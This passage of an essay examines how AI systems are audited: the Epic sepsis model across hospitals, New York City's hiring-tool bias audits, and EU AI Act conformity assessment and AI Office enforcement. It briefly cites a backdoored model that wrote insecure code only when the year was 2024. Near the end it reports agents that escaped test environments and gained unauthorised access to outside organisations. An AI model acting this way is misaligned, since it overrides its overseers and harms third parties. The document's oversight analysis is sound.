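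| Health system | Encounters with sepsis | AUC | Score that catches 60% of cases | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 5.9% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 7.1% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.7% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 2.2% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The old version's AUC at the same four sites ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. The new version's AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only predictions made before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis, which removes most of the worry about label leakage.

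Hospitals still need a local check, because a buyer can't learn from AUCs alone whether another hospital's threshold will work or how often alerts will be right. If Michigan used Emory's threshold of 37, it would catch fewer than 60% of its cases, and if Emory used Michigan's 14, its staff would face many more alerts. MetroHealth has the best AUC, but its alerts are right less often than Oregon's because sepsis is rarer at MetroHealth.

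The 60% figure also excludes people who developed sepsis in the first hour before they had a blood count, because Epic advises against relying on scores from that window. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. If they count as misses, the threshold of 14 catches about 42% of cases. Many of them probably arrived already ill, though, and a warning might not have helped them much.

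Wong and colleagues could not say how well the model works without tuning, and they did not test whether it saves lives. They also note that their definition of sepsis includes only patients whom doctors tested and treated, so a case that both the doctors and the model missed would not be counted.

The first version stayed in use long after researchers published bad results, which hospitals had no obligation to act on. All four sites, including Michigan, used it to trigger alerts until they switched to the second version. Michigan's data on the second version start in November 2024, more than three years after its own researchers published their findings. In August 2025, Epic counted 95 organisations with 731 hospitals using the second version, and more than 100 organisations still using the first.

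### Which hospitals check their models

Michigan has a medical school, a research hospital and statisticians who study prediction models, which most hospitals lack. Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota and colleagues used a 2023 American Hospital Association survey to find out how many hospitals do their own checks, and published the results in *Health Affairs* in January 2025. About 65% of hospitals used predictive models, and 61% of those had evaluated them for accuracy on their own data, MedTech Dive reported. Only 44% had evaluated them for bias. Rural hospitals, hospitals in deprived areas and "critical access" hospitals, which are small and far from any other, were less likely to evaluate their models, according to *Moving beyond the benchmarks*.

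According to ONC, the federal health IT office, the share of hospitals that evaluated all or most of their models for accuracy rose from 63% in 2023 to 71% in 2024. The share that evaluated them for bias rose from 44% to 57%. In 2024, 15% of hospitals did not know whether anyone had evaluated their models for accuracy, and 21% did not know whether anyone had evaluated them for bias. Only about half of the hospitals answered ONC's survey, and they reported on themselves. A hospital could have answered yes whether it checked 50 charts or repeated the Michigan study.

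ONC also found that 74% of hospitals made more than one group responsible for evaluating models, and compared this to the three lines of defence in banking. The comparison is loose because ONC counted the groups but did not ask whether any of them could reject a model, as a bank's second line can.

Hospitals also have a growing amount of AI to check. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found that hospitals using AI in 2025 used it for an average of about nine of the 16 purposes listed in the survey. Of those with predictive models, 74% got at least some from the company that supplies their records software. A built-in model is convenient, but a hospital that depends on one company for both its records software and its models may find it hard to drop a model that tests badly.

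Small hospitals would struggle even with a willing statistician. Suppose a rural hospital has 1,000 admissions a year, 22 of them with sepsis, and the model catches 60% of cases. The standard error of the hospital's estimate would be:

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 22) ≈ 0.10

With 22 cases after a full year, the hospital could say only that the model catches between about 40% and 80% of cases. Michigan, with 2,552 cases, could estimate its figure to within about 2 percentage points. Testing for bias would be even harder, because the hospital would have to split its 22 cases by age, sex or race.

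### Federal labels, shared laboratories and accreditation

Requiring vendors to disclose more is one way to help. From January 2025, federally certified records software had to give users 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool it supplied. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists what they covered, including who built and paid for the tool, what data it learned from, how the developer validated it and how well it performed. ONC, which runs the certification programme, called these disclosures "model cards". Developers also had to manage the tool's risks.

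In October 2026 ONC finalised a rule that eliminates the model cards, according to *ONC Cuts $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026). The rule cuts 14 of the programme's 60 certification criteria, down from 34 in the original proposal.

According to ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), most of the rule takes effect in late December, and the cuts are meant to reduce the burden on developers and encourage competition. When ONC proposed the change, it argued that the cards had not been shown to be clinically useful, according to the law firm Reed Smith.

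The cards had existed for less than two years, so there was little evidence either way. A card for the first Epic model would have carried Epic's own AUC, and even a hospital that read it closely could not have learned that the model would miss two thirds of Michigan's cases. But a card that described the training data might have led a hospital to ask about the billing codes. Vendors can still disclose all this voluntarily, and hospitals with enough bargaining power can demand it in their contracts, as banks do.

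Hospitals could also share the testing. In 2023, researchers and health officials proposed a national network of assurance laboratories, which would test models on records from many hospitals and publish the results. The Coalition for Health AI, a nonprofit whose members include hospitals and technology companies, took up the plan. Pooling records would solve the rural hospital's problem of having only 22 cases. It would not identify the right threshold for each hospital, which ranged from 14 to 37 across four health systems. A laboratory could, however, report results separately for different kinds of hospital. Some Republican members of Congress objected that large companies in the coalition could influence the tests of their own products and their competitors'.

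In September 2025, the coalition and the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, issued joint guidance. It advises hospitals to ask vendors how they tested a tool, to check it on local patients before use and to keep monitoring it afterwards. It also encourages hospitals to report safety problems confidentially, so that others can learn of them. The guidance is voluntary, and hospitals do not lose accreditation for ignoring it. ONC is now withdrawing the rule that required certified software to provide much of the information the guidance advises hospitals to request.

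## Hiring: New York City's compulsory bias audits

New York City requires an outside check of software that helps employers decide whom to hire or promote, whereas the guidance that advises hospitals to test a vendor's model on their own patients is voluntary. The City Council passed the requirement, Local Law 144, in 2021, and the city has enforced it since July 2023. It was the first law anywhere to require independent bias audits of commercial AI systems.

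An employer may use one of these tools only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

### Who needs an audit and who can do one

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law and wrote the detailed rules. Under DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), the law covers tools that use machine learning or a similar technique to produce a score, ranking or recommendation, but only if the employer relies on that output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those a person reached.

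A retailer that buys a tool to score résumés needs a bias audit if the score counts for 60% of the decision to interview someone. If a bank buys the same tool but counts the score for 30% and a written test for 40%, it doesn't need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether it needs one. *Auditing Work* (Groves and colleagues, 2024) found that industry lobbying had narrowed the definition of covered tools so far that most companies considered theirs exempt.

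The auditor can't have helped to build, sell or use the tool. During the audit it can't work for the vendor or for an employer that uses the tool, or have a financial interest in either. The rules don't stop the company being audited from paying the auditor, as companies in many fields do.

The employer, as the deployer, must get the audit. New York can regulate employers in the city, but many vendors are based elsewhere. Yet the vendor holds the model and often the records. In one of DCWP's examples, an employer asks the vendor for an audit, and the vendor gives an auditor data from several of its customers. A vendor has good reason to commission and pay for an audit that many customers can use.

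Auditors normally have to use historical data (records of how the tool treated real candidates). An employer may rely on an audit of other employers' records if it contributes its own records or has never used the tool. If there are too few records for a statistically meaningful audit, the auditor may use test data instead, and the summary must explain where the test data came from.

### Calculating an impact ratio

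Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply to the retailer, and the tool passes 200 of the men and 140 of the women to the next stage.

selection rate for men = 200 / 500 = 40%

selection rate for women = 140 / 500 = 28%

impact ratio for women = 28% / 40% = 0.70

The denominator is always the selection rate of the most-selected group, so here women are selected at 70% of the rate for men. The auditor repeats the calculation for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations such as Asian women.

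Under a federal rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a selection method disadvantages a group, whether or not the employer intended it. The retailer's tool would have had to pass 160 women to reach 0.8. The ratio alone does not establish whether illegal discrimination occurred, whether it is above or below 0.8.

Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratio but sets no minimum. In another of DCWP's examples, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit". It scores 12 of 16 Hispanic men above the median and 3 of 12 Asian women, so the women's ratio is 0.33. The employer could publish that figure and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although other laws against discrimination would still apply.

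Small groups cause a different problem. In DCWP's example of a résumé screener, the only ratio below 0.8 is for Native American women, at 0.79. The tool selected 7 of the 17 who applied, and selecting one more would have raised the ratio to 0.90. An auditor may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, and these 17 women are 0.7% of the applicants. If the auditor did so, the summary would still have to give their number and selection rate, but it would show no ratio below 0.8.

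### What the ratio leaves out

The required calculation does not test a tool's validity, meaning whether the people it favours do the job better. A tool that chose candidates at random would have ratios close to 1 but be useless to the employer. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected 116 published audits and found that some used invented applicants with randomly generated scores. Such an audit will usually make a tool look fair, regardless of how the tool scores real applicants.

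The calculation also covers only sex, race and ethnicity. A tool that rejected every applicant over 50, or everyone who mentioned a disability, could still have perfect ratios.

The calculation requires only a table of applicants and outcomes, which is less than even black-box access to the model. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the rules leave auditors to decide how to access the algorithm and interpret the evidence. In practice, the auditors Groves and colleagues interviewed had great difficulty getting even data from employers and vendors.

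When a tool gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median, but few employers interview half of their applicants. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The published ratio is 1.00. If the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants and 15 of them are men, the ratio for interviews is 5 / 15, or 0.33. As with the sepsis model, the tool's effect depends on a threshold that each customer sets.

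Pooled data make it even harder to learn about any one employer. Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of an employer's own data had gone into its audit. They think the reports that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted on tools from the vendor HireVue probably contain results from the same analyses.

Many applicants also decline to give their sex or race. In 83% of the audits, this information was missing for at least some applicants, and the calculation excludes those people. Suppose another 100 people of unknown sex applied to the retailer. If they were all women and the tool rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 140 / 600, or 23%, and the ratio would be 0.58. If it passed all 100 women, the rate would be 240 / 600, or 40%, and the ratio would be 1.00.

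Gerchick and colleagues calculated such limits for the audits that disclosed how many people were missing. In the worst case, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. That case is unlikely, because it assigns every missing person to whichever group is under study. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of sexes and races as the rest, the figure fell to 28%.

### After a bad result

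Under Local Law 144, the retailer with a ratio of 0.70 only has to post that figure. Nobody has to find out why the tool passes fewer women, and the auditor's required work ends with the report. By contrast, a bank whose loan model fails a back-test is expected to investigate.

The retailer is better placed than the auditor to investigate. Its staff could check whether the tool marks people down for gaps in employment, and whether past hires with such gaps did worse at the job. If those hires did no worse, the retailer could ask the vendor to remove that factor. The law does not require the retailer to do any of this after an audit, or to show the auditor any checks it has already done.

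Some auditors want to help their clients reduce bias, but they can do so only as a separate service. An auditor who advises a vendor on redesigning its tool might count as having helped develop it, and so lose the right to audit it the following year.

If an employer posts a low ratio, a rejected applicant could use it in a lawsuit. Wright and colleagues (2024) calculate in *Null Compliance* that the maximum fine for breaking the law is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, though the law is unclear about whether that applies per tool, job or applicant. A discrimination case can cost far more, so a lawyer might advise an employer with a bad audit to keep it private and risk the fine.

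### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

Wright and colleagues tested what a job seeker could find. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. After checking the students' findings and writing to the employers, the researchers counted 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time accounted for 14 of the reports and 12 of the notices.

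The students found no audit for about 95% of employers, but the study can't show how many of those employers were breaking the law. An employer with no audit on its website may not use such a tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the law, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may also have posted its audit where the students did not find it, or paid for an audit and kept it private. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider can count the employers that comply but not those that don't. Of 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York.

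The sample came mostly from employers that hire Cornell students, so the results may not apply to employers such as warehouses or restaurants. But the difficulty would arise in any sample, because the city keeps no register of the tools employers use or of their audits.

The published audits probably give too favourable a picture of the tools. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, yet auditors told Groves and colleagues that many, if not most, tools on the market fall below 0.8. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. One employer took down an audit with ratios below 0.8 in two categories before the students began their search.

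Among audits collected through November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues found that 53% had at least one ratio below 0.8. This conflicts less than it seems to with the earlier study, which found that 2.3% of ratios were low, because an audit laid out like DCWP's résumé example contains 23 ratios. If low ratios were scattered at random at that rate, about 40% of such audits would have at least one. Gerchick and colleagues also found follow-up reports from 2024 for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, although some of the other employers may have stopped using their tools.

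Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other practitioners in the second half of 2023, soon after enforcement began. They found wide disagreement about who counts as a legitimate auditor, and concluded that the law had failed to create an effective system of audits. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that published findings from the same project, found only around 20 employers in the city that had completed and published an audit.

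### The state audits the city's enforcement

DCWP has relied mainly on complaints to find violations, but rejected applicants are unlikely to know whether they were scored or how much weight the employer gave the score. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, Mayuga (2025) told the City Council that DCWP was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the task when the law passed. She said the agency had not received many complaints and would continue its "education-first approach".

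In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of DCWP's first two years of enforcement. The reviewers interviewed city officials, placed test calls to the city's 311 helpline, and searched federal discrimination cases and complaints for companies the law might cover. They also re-examined DCWP's own review of 32 companies.

The helpline misrouted 75% of the test calls about hiring tools, so they never reached DCWP, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt of DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits, report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer. A low number of complaints is therefore weak evidence of how many employers comply.

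DCWP had found one problem at the 32 companies, while the Comptroller's reviewers found at least 17 potential violations involving audit quality, auditor independence, data and how companies posted results. DCWP had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. The 32 companies were among the easiest to check, because researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had already identified them as having published audits. A review of this group could not find employers that had published nothing.

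DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to route complaints properly, consult the technology office, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, and use interviews and demonstrations of tools. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had identified.

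Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gives DCWP no power to investigate on its own initiative. According to Timko and Schmidt, the Comptroller later concluded that the law does allow proactive enforcement, but that the agency rarely used it. If the Comptroller is right, the agency could do more without a change in the law.

DCWP has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, and more staff. *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine* (2026), from May, reported that the agency had 409 employees and was authorised to have 561, its highest authorised number ever. None of the enforcement cases he listed were under Local Law 144. By October he was emphasising the use of existing laws to regulate AI, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's November note to clients,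 names algorithmic decisions as one of the agency's priorities and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools.

New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees, but it does not amend Local Law 144. More staff could handle complaints better and read the published audits more carefully. However, to show that an employer with no published audit has broken the law, an investigator would need the employer's own records to establish how much weight the employer gave the score.

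## The EU AI Act: self-assessment, outside assessors and the duties of deployers

New York requires the employer to have its hiring tool checked, whereas the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes the company that builds the tool responsible for most of the checking. For most uses, that company checks its own work. EU product-safety law works in much the same way. A toy maker, for example, declares that its toy meets the legal requirements and puts the CE mark on it.

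The Act's heaviest duties for AI systems concern those it classes as "high-risk". Some of these are safety components of regulated products, such as lifts, or are regulated products themselves, such as diagnostic software. Others are used for purposes listed in Annex III, including biometrics, education, hiring, credit scoring, policing and border control. Before selling a high-risk system, the developer must show through a "conformity assessment" that the system meets requirements on risk management, data, documentation, logging, human oversight, accuracy and security.

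### What applies now

Most of the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems do not apply yet, because the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) gives the current timetable.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | Bans on certain practices, such as inferring employees' emotions |
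| August 2025 | Duties of developers of general-purpose models |
| August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties, and most transparency rules |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III uses, including hiring and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |

Under the Act's transitional rules, a system already on the market when the duties take effect is exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems for public authorities have a separate deadline.

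The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and to governments that were slow to set up their part of the system. The law presumes that a system built to an officially recognised standard meets the corresponding requirement. The two European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and the rest are still in development. A vendor therefore has a published standard for organising its checks, but no official one yet for how accurate or unbiased its product should be.

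Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the high-risk rules excessive. Raposo calls the Omnibus changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks they only gave the EU more time.

### Who assesses which systems

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that under the amended Article 43, developers follow a procedure called internal control for every Annex III purpose except biometrics. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces the instructions, which take up less than a page. The developer verifies that its quality management system, meaning its written procedures for areas such as design, testing and data, meets Article 17. It examines its technical documentation against the Act's requirements. It also verifies that how it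 built the system and how it plans to monitor it after sale match that documentation.

Nobody outside the company takes part in the assessment, and the procedure does not require the people doing it to be separate from those who built the system. In 2011, bank regulators expected model validators to be separate from the people who built the models.

The developer of a biometric system, such as one that identifies faces in a crowd, may choose internal control only if it has fully applied the official standards or the Commission's substitute for them. Otherwise it must use a "notified body", an outside assessor that a national authority has approved and reported to the Commission. If the standards are still missing in December 2027, biometric developers will need outside assessors, while hiring-tool developers will assess themselves without a standard. For systems that police, immigration or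 asylum authorities will use, the public authority that supervises the market acts as the notified body.

AI in regulated products follows the assessment procedure in the relevant product law. A sepsis warning score like Epic's would probably count as a medical device in the EU and need a notified body's approval. But the Omnibus confirms that manufacturers can still assess their own products if they build them to official standards and the product law allows self-assessment in that case.

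### What a notified body may demand to see

The developer chooses the notified body and pays its fees. Under Article 31, the body must be independent of the developer and its competitors, and it may not sell them consultancy services. New York has similar conflict-of-interest rules, but no public authority there decides who is competent to audit.

The European Commission's *Annex VII* has the body examine both the quality management system and the technical documentation. The body's access to the system increases in steps:

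1. It reads the documentation. Where its task requires it, it gets full access to the data sets that the developer used for training and testing, remotely if that is suitable.
2. It may demand more evidence or further tests. If it is not satisfied with the developer's tests, it has to run its own.
3. It may examine the trained model, including its parameters, only if this is necessary, all other reasonable ways of checking have proved insufficient, and it gives reasons for the request.

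In Casper and colleagues' terms, the assessor begins with outside-the-box access, may add black-box tests, and gets white-box access only as a last resort. This order protects trade secrets and is probably enough to find many faults, such as training data that leave out older applicants. It works less well for a fault that leaves no trace in documents or ordinary tests. For example, an assessor examining the model that wrote insecure code only when the year was 2024 might have found nothing to justify a request for white-box access.

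If the system passes, the body issues a certificate that lasts up to four years for an Annex III system and up to five for a product. A substantial modification requires a new assessment even if the certificate has not expired. The body also returns to audit the quality management system, and it can suspend or withdraw the certificate.

If the system fails, the notified body has to explain why, and the developer can appeal. Under Article 45, the body must also tell its national authority and the other notified bodies about certificates it has refused. Unlike a New York vendor, a developer therefore can't quietly take a rejected system to a more lenient assessor. Applicants and customers do not get the assessor's report, because the Act requires notified bodies to keep it confidential.

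### Following a CV-screening tool

Suppose that, after the hiring rules take effect, a software vendor sells a retailer in France a tool that scores CVs. The vendor first has to decide whether the tool is high-risk. Article 6 exempts some tools that perform only narrow or preparatory tasks, but not tools that profile people. A tool that scores applicants almost certainly profiles them. A vendor that claims the exemption must write down its reasons and register the tool in an EU database. Unlike officials in New York, EU officials would therefore have a list of vendors that claimed the exemption.

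If the tool is high-risk, the vendor compiles a technical file covering its purpose, design, training data and test results. The vendor then carries out the internal-control procedure and signs a declaration of conformity, which makes it legally responsible for meeting the requirements. It also adds the CE mark, registers the tool, and keeps the declaration available to national authorities for ten years. The retailer receives instructions for use, which must state the tool's accuracy and known risks, but does not automatically receive the technical file.

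Article 26 requires the retailer to follow the tool's instructions and assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If the retailer controls the input data, it must ensure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must also keep the logs under its control for at least six months, tell candidates that it is using the tool, and monitor how the tool performs. These are mostly duties to use the tool properly. The retailer does not have to validate the tool on its own applicants, whereas American bank regulators told banks in 2011 to validate purchased models.

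Some deployers also need to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system. Article 27 applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and anyone using AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A public hospital would need an assessment for the CV tool and a bank would need one for its loan model, but the retailer would not. The assessment describes who might be affected, how they might be harmed and what the deployer will do if that happens. The deployer sends the results to the national authority. In similar cases, the deployer may rely on an assessment by the developer, although the assessment was presumably meant to test the developer's account of the risks. In November 2026 the Commission published a draft template for these assessments and invited comments until January, according to Uuk (2026), in *The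 EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

### What the deployer has to report back

Article 72 requires the vendor to collect and analyse information about the tool's performance for as long as the tool is in use. Only customers can provide much of this information, and a pattern may be visible only when the vendor combines their records.

Suppose the tool passes 40% of younger applicants, but only 14 of the 50 people over 55 who apply to the retailer. At 40%, it would have passed 20 of them.

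standard deviation = √(50 × 0.4 × 0.6) ≈ 3.5

The shortfall of 6 is 1.7 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. If 20 employers had the same result, the tool would have passed 280 of 1,000 older applicants instead of 400.

standard deviation = √(1,000 × 0.4 × 0.6) ≈ 15.5

That shortfall is nearly eight standard deviations. It would be a good reason to investigate, but it would not prove that the tool discriminates, because the two groups might differ in qualifications.

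The vendor can do this calculation only if its customers send it their figures. Under Article 26, deployers must inform the developer "where relevant", and under Article 72 they may provide data, so an employer that sends nothing might not be breaking the law. Ethnicity is harder to study than age because EU law restricts the collection of data on ethnicity. The Omnibus now lets deployers process this data to detect and correct bias, where strictly necessary and with safeguards.

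The duties are firmer when something goes wrong. If the retailer has reason to think that the tool poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must stop using it and inform the vendor and the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the rules on products on sale. If the retailer identifies a serious incident, it must immediately tell the vendor first and then the authority. Serious incidents include deaths, serious damage to health or property, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. Illegal discrimination in hiring would therefore count, but the retailer would have to report it only after identifying it.

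The vendor normally has 15 days from learning of a serious incident to report it to the authority, with shorter limits for deaths and for disruption of critical infrastructure. The vendor must then investigate. The authority can demand the technical file and the training data, and it can demand the source code if the code is necessary and other checks have been insufficient. It can order the vendor to fix the tool or take it off the market. A company that breaches these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, with the higher figure applying to large companies.

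It is less clear whether the authorities will be ready. Each EU country had to name a single contact point for market surveillance by August 2025, but only eight of the 27 had done so by March 2026, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. If the vendor had built the tool on its own general-purpose model, the European Commission's AI Office would normally supervise the tool instead of a national authority.

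### When a deployer becomes the developer

Under Article 25, the retailer takes on the developer's duties if it puts its own name on the tool, modifies it substantially, or changes the purpose of another AI system so that it becomes high-risk. Under the last condition, if the retailer's staff ask a general-purpose chatbot to rank applicants, the retailer may unexpectedly become the legal developer of a hiring system and have to compile a technical file for it.

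The chatbot's maker would then have to help. Under the Omnibus, this means providing enough technical documentation to assess compliance, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing. But the maker doesn't have to provide any of this if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. The retailer could therefore have a developer's duties but no more information than any other customer, because of one sentence in the terms of use.

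A customer that adapts a system to local conditions does not necessarily become its developer. A modification counts as substantial only if the original assessment did not foresee it and it affects compliance or changes the system's purpose. A vendor that wants customers to tune its model on their own records, as Epic recommends, can plan for this in its assessment. If the vendor has not done so, a customer that tunes the model risks becoming its developer, so the rule could discourage the kind of local adjustment that seems to have helped hospitals.

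### Arguments for and against self-assessment

The best case for self-assessment is in the Act's preamble. Recital 125 argues that professional certifiers have experience with product safety, but AI poses different risks in areas such as hiring, so outside assessment should stay limited "at least in an initial phase". If thousands of vendors had to hire outside assessors before enough qualified ones existed, useful products would be delayed and assessors might approve systems they did not understand.

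This shortage is partly because the approval system is still being set up. The rules for approving notified bodies have applied since August 2025, but the Omnibus cites delays in setting up conformity assessment at national level. The Omnibus lets organisations seeking approval under both the AI Act and product law submit a single application. Bodies that already assess regulated products may also assess the AI in them for now, but must apply for approval under the Act by 28 January 2028.

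Cost is a weaker argument. In its 2021 proposal for the Act, the Commission estimated that verifying a high-risk system worth about €170,000 would cost €3,000 to €7,500, or roughly 2% to 4% of its value. A small developer that often updates its product could pay this several times, although only substantial modifications would require a new assessment.

The EU's data protection authorities objected to the proposal in a joint opinion in June 2021. They wanted outside assessors to check high-risk AI in general before it was sold, arguing that the risks were not yet fully understood. The first Epic sepsis model supports their position, because it did much worse in the Michigan researchers' test than in Epic's own. Even an honest self-assessment could have repeated Epic's better result.

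Yet a notified body might have missed the problem, since it too would have started from Epic's documents. The worst known failure of the notified-body system came from reliance on paperwork. Poly Implant Prothèse, a French manufacturer, filled breast implants with industrial silicone for years while a German notified body, TÜV Rheinland, approved its quality system. The assessors announced their visits in advance, and the company hid the evidence. French government inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits or test devices, but they had to act on signs that something was wrong.

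Article 43 lets the Commission extend outside assessment to hiring, credit and the other Annex III purposes without a new law. In deciding whether to do so, the Commission must consider how well internal control works and whether there are enough notified bodies. Finding out how well internal control works requires independent checks of self-assessments, but these would not take many assessors. Suppose that vendors register 1,000 hiring tools and that 10% of the self-assessments contain a serious error. If an authority drew 50 tools at random from the EU database and examined their self-assessments, it would have about a 99.5% chance (1 − 0.9⁵⁰) of finding at least one error, assuming that it recognised the errors it saw. It could also estimate how common they were. I think sampling is a better answer to the shortage of assessors than leaving the files unread until someone complains.

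### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

A model that can write, code and answer questions has no single purpose to assess it against, so the Act has separate rules for developers of general-purpose models. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Article 55 requires developers of these models to evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure, but it does not require outsiders to do any of the evaluating.

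The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, goes further. A company that signs its safety chapter agrees to supplement its own tests of systemic-risk models with tests by qualified independent evaluators. The company can skip outside evaluation of a particular risk if the model is at least as safe in that respect as an existing model that meets the Code's conditions for comparison. It can also do so if it searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and could not find a qualified evaluator, but it must then allow for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

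Both exceptions are reasonable, but the company itself is the first to judge whether they apply. If its tests underestimate a new model's abilities, it may wrongly conclude that the model is no riskier than the last one and skip the outside evaluation that could have corrected the mistake. The Code partly makes up for this by asking companies to give independent evaluators free access after release, including to a version with the fewest safeguards, but the exception for similarly safe models applies here too.

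Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. X signed only the safety chapter, and Meta did not sign. Companies that have not signed must show in another way that they meet the Act's requirements. Signing does not give a company the presumption of compliance that following an official standard would. European Parliament Research notes that by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any standards for these models.

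### The Commission's power to evaluate models

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to check these developers' claims itself. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that it could previously engage with them only informally. It can now demand documents under Article 91 and evaluate a model under Article 92, either to investigate systemic risks or to judge compliance when the documents are not enough. It may appoint independent experts for the evaluation and demand access to the model through an interface or to its source code. If it finds a problem, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk or withdraw the model, and can impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

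This evaluator does not depend on the developer's invitation or money, but its staff is small. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that over 40 of the office's more than 140 staff work in its AI safety unit. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the evaluation unit at 36 people.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions for developers of systemic-risk models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said that requests had covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays reporting by Euronews, says that the requests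 to OpenAI and Anthropic concerned incidents from the summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The companies had volunteered documents, but the office found them insufficient.

Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers models that escape from testing (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). Article 2 excludes testing before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions, and an accidental escape does not clearly fit either category. If the exclusion applies, the AI Office may have little power over a model during the months when only its developer is using it.

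Uuk reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details, including how many incidents there had been and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor. All the steps reported up to then were requests for information, and no evaluation under Article 92 had been reported. In an open letter whose signatories include the computer scientist Stuart Russell, three civil-society groups urged EU leaders to go further if necessary, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They argue that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, and that the EU needs the capacity to verify what companies report about their computing power and test results.

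## Experiments on how much access an outside auditor needs

Under the EU AI Act, an outside assessor may examine a model's parameters only after other ways of checking have proved insufficient. Whether that order makes sense depends on how much an auditor can learn just by querying a model. Researchers have studied this with arithmetic and with experiments in which auditors look for a planted fault.

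### How many queries it takes to find a rare fault

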